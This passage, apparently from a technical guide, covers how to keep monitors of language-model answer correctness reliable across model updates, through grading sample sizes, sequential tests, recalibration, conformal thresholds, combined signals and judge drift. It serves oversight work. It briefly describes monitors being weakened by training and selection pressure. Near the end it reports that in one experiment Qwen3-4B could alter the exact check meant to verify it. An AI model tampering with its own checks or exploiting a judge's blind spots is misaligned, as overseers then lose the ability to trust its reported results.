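Suppose that 2% of accepted answers were wrong before the update, and the operator wants to notice if the rate has risen to 5%. Checking about 200 randomly chosen accepted answers is enough. If the operator investigates whenever eight or more of them are wrong, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm if the error rate is still 2%, and a 79% chance of detecting a rise to 5%.

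More generally, for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the number of answers is about

n = (1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the error rate that the operator wants to rule out and p₁ is the actual rate. The first three rows of the table use this formula, and the last uses the version for two samples.

| Goal | Accepted answers to grade |
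|---|---|
| Notice a rise from a known 2% to 5% | 190 |
| Notice a rise from a known 2% to 3% | 1,400 |
| Show that the rate is below 5% when it is 2% | 250 |
| Tell apart two models with rates of 2% and 5%, neither known beforehand | 460 from each |

An operator who wants the same assurance for medical and legal questions separately needs a full sample of each.

Measuring AUROC requires flagged answers too, and the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of wrong answers in the sample, because they are usually rarer than right ones. With 50 wrong answers and 250 right ones, a measured AUROC of 0.80 could easily be off by 0.07. A sample of this size would reveal a collapse in AUROC but not a small decline.

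Many operators grade a few answers every day instead of a batch after each update. Repeating an ordinary significance test as the grades come in is misleading, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. When Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran such a test at the 5% level after every new observation, it raised an alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li uses a test based on betting instead. An operator could apply it to a monitor's error rate by starting with a score of 1 and multiplying it by 2.5 for each accepted answer that turns out wrong and by 0.969 for each that turns out right. If the error rate is still 2%, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks it. If the error rate is 5%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 200 answers on average.

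A strong language model can do much of this grading for about 31 cents per 200 judgments, at the prices Li reports. Human grades are the main expense, but the operator still needs some because the grading model can change too.

### Choosing a repair

The operator should compare the new model's AUROC and its error rate at a fixed coverage, such as the most confident 80% of answers, with those of the old model. Comparing the models at a fixed threshold would be misleading, because a threshold of 0.90 might accept 60% of the old model's answers and 95% of the new one's.

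| Result on the graded sample | Repair |
|---|---|
| The ranking is about as good, but the old threshold accepts a different share of answers | Move the threshold |
| The ranking is about as good, but another system uses the scores as probabilities | Recalibrate |
| The ranking is clearly worse | Add a second signal or replace the first |
| Nearly all answers have the same score | Stop using the signal |

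Error at fixed coverage can improve while AUROC gets worse. If the new model makes far fewer mistakes, its accepted answers may contain fewer errors even though the monitor is worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The system is then safer, but the monitor contributes less to its safety.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested a similar procedure on language models that score research proposals. Their audit needs about 200 calls to the new model. It checks first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does when the same model scores the proposals twice, and finally whether the scores have only shifted up or down overall. In one of three updates, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the new scores had the same value, but the written comments still differed from proposal to proposal, so an operator who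 read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

In the other two updates, the scores still varied, but a linear conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Even an update that mostly raises or lowers scores overall can therefore leave differences that no new threshold removes. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, for example, the two models disagreed on whether a proposal passed the threshold in 33% of cases, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. Zhang and Yang set the audit's cut-offs after seeing some of their data, so an operator should treat these cut-offs as starting points.

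### What recalibration and fine-tuning recover

Recalibration works well if the graded answers resemble those the monitor will score. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted a temperature either on the same kind of questions or on a general set of instructions and answers. They also developed a training method that raises the entropy of a model's predictions while keeping its answers accurate. The table gives the ECE, and the last column shows the results of this training method on the general set.

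| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from general data | Training on general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

A temperature fitted on the wrong kind of data made two of the four models worse than no correction. The new training method carried over better, but it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether training improved the ranking or only lowered confidence. Because the method deliberately raises entropy, it also puts direct pressure on any entropy-based monitor, which would need a new threshold and a new AUROC check.

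Supervised fine-tuning can restore discrimination as well as calibration. Xie and colleagues found that it improved both in Qwen3-4B, whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning. It raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, whereas GRPO on the same data left it almost unchanged at 0.809. For mathematics and trivia, they fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.5% to 94.6% after training on these solutions but fell to 83.1% after training on the dataset's.

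However, the training data covered all seven test tasks and included the question "Is this answer correct?", which supplied the monitor's signal on mathematics and trivia. The researchers had therefore trained part of the signal directly on graded answers, much as a developer fits a probe. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so training on it should favour honest confidence, but the experiment doesn't show that the improvement extends to other tasks. Xie and colleagues warn that confidence may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. The repair also changes the model again, so the operator has to grade a fresh sample afterwards.

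An operator could send the riskiest questions back to the old model instead of repairing the signal. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It is hard to find the questions on which the new model has become worse. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence identified the new errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. But without grades, an operator doesn't know which questions the old model answered correctly, and on the full set the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.63. One likely reason is that the new model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those back gains nothing.

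When Gemma 2 replaced Gemma 1.1, sending 10% of questions back to the old model raised accuracy by 1.8 points on a set of programming tasks. In two other cases that Sheng and Lu highlight, accuracy did not clearly improve, because the old model also replaced the new model's correct answers with wrong ones.

### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that corrects itself continuously. It builds on conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The ordinary version sets the size of these sets from past cases and assumes that new cases resemble them, which is often false after an update. The adaptive version changes its setting after each case:

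α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target error rate, err(t) is 1 if the set at step t did not contain the right answer and 0 if it did, and γ is the step size. A lower α(t) produces larger sets. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so the changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data, and it holds even if an adversary picks every case. If α(t) falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, so α(t) rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so α(t) falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since each update adds γ(α − err(t)), a lasting gap between the error rate and α would push it out of this range. After T steps, the average error rate differs from α by at most

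(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ).

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the limit is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 graded cases and 18 points after 1,000. After 200 cases it is 90 points, which guarantees almost nothing. A larger step size of γ = 0.05 lowers the limit to 1.9 points after 1,000 cases, but each miss then shifts the setting by 0.045, so set sizes fluctuate much more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, with a target of 90% correct sets. On the four stocks they show, the share of correct sets stayed within the range expected from chance. A version with a fixed setting strayed far from the target, for instance on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the method's guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction because it holds only on average over the whole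 stream. Errors can still cluster in the days after an update.

An operator could use the same rule to set a monitor's threshold, by counting an error whenever the monitor accepts a wrong answer. If the monitor flags everything when α(t) is below zero, then by the same argument, accepted errors can't exceed a share α of all questions in the long run. But this limit holds even if the signal is useless. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong and has the same confidence in every answer. With a target of 5%, the threshold would switch between accepting everything and flagging everything. The monitor would accept about one answer in six, and 30% of those would be wrong, so accepted errors would make up 5% of all questions. The equivalent problem with answer sets is that they can grow too large to use.

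The method also needs the right answer after every step. This is realistic for forecasts of tomorrow's stock prices, but nobody grades most of a language model's answers.

### Signals kept out of training

Keeping a signal out of training and selection removes the most direct pressure on it. Prasad and colleagues never used their detection probes to supply a reward, and the probes worked almost as well after training as before. But a signal kept out of training can still become less reliable. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, even judges that had no part in training became much less accurate. Preference training can also make sampled answers more alike, which lowers semantic entropy even when it isn't part of the reward.

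Developers put further pressure on a held-out signal if they use it to choose between models. If ten candidate models all have an error rate of 5% among accepted answers, and the developer grades 200 answers from each, the lowest measured error rate will average about 2.8% by chance. Grading a new sample from the chosen model corrects this underestimate.

A new sample doesn't help if the developer chose the model because it set off few alarms. That criterion favours overconfident models, which will set off few alarms on new questions too. Choosing by graded errors avoids this problem. Selection by a summary measure is common. For example, Jin and colleagues chose each method's settings by the lowest ECE, as long as accuracy stayed above 80% of its original level. This can favour a model whose confidence is right on average but ranks its answers poorly.

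### Combining signals

Two signals can be better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.75 and roughly normal scores. The best combination reaches 0.83 if their errors are independent, but only 0.78 if their scores have a correlation of 0.5 among right answers and among wrong ones.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined entropy with a probe that predicts from the question whether the model will answer correctly. The table shows how well each signal detected errors on TriviaQA on its own.

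| Model | Correlation between scores | Probe, AUROC | Semantic entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Combining an entropy signal with the probe generally improved AUROC and lowered the error rate at a given coverage on three sets of questions. It helped separate answers that semantic entropy can't, because questions with zero entropy still had different probe scores. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no threshold on an entropy signal alone could bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly everything, and adding the probe lowered this limit. But on the hardest set, MedicalQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the monitor meet its error targets. The probe also needs graded answers, and the weights used to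 combine the two signals may be wrong after the model is updated.

Two signals can be weakly correlated and still both be uninformative. Liu tested a cascade that checks token entropy first and uses a second signal only when entropy is inconclusive. The second signal measures how similar a question is to others in the dataset, and its correlation with entropy was only 0.12. On TruthfulQA, the cascade had an AUROC of 0.538, compared with 0.532 when both signals ran on every question. The cascade skipped 57% of the second checks, but neither version was much better than chance.

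Liu cites a rise in GSM8K accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%, at 50% coverage, as evidence for the cascade. But that experiment used only token entropy, so it supports selective prediction but not combining signals. Sheng and Lu found that combining several measures of how two model versions differ rarely beat the best single measure.

A combined score comes under the same optimization pressure as any single signal if developers train on it or use it to choose between models. A model can raise the score through whichever component is easiest to change. Combining signals also offers little protection against training that affects all of them, for example by making the model confident in the same wrong answers every time.

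### Checks by another model or an exact test

Tan, Sun and colleagues showed that a probe on a second model's activations can catch errors that the first model makes with low uncertainty. Answers can also be checked against outside evidence. In the TruthfulQA categories where token entropy failed, Liu used a language-inference model to compare the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers, and detected errors with an AUROC of 0.678. This test is idealized because an operator would have to find the evidence instead of starting with the right answer.

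The checking model, or judge, can also change without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge regrade a fixed set of human-graded items at regular intervals. Since the items and human grades stay the same, any change in the judge's scores must come from the judge. In tests with two kinds of text, this method detected a silent switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs of the main configuration. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, which also made the monitored system look worse, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first kind of text and in all 240 on the second. The procedure cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade every item.

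When developers reward a model for satisfying the judge, or keep whichever version the judge rates highest, they favour errors that the judge misses. Retesting the judge on the existing human-graded items won't reveal this, because the judge hasn't changed. The operator would need new human grades of the model's latest answers, or an exact check such as a proof checker or programming tests. An exact check leaves much less room for exploitation, provided the model can't change it. In Wong and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3-4B could change the check.
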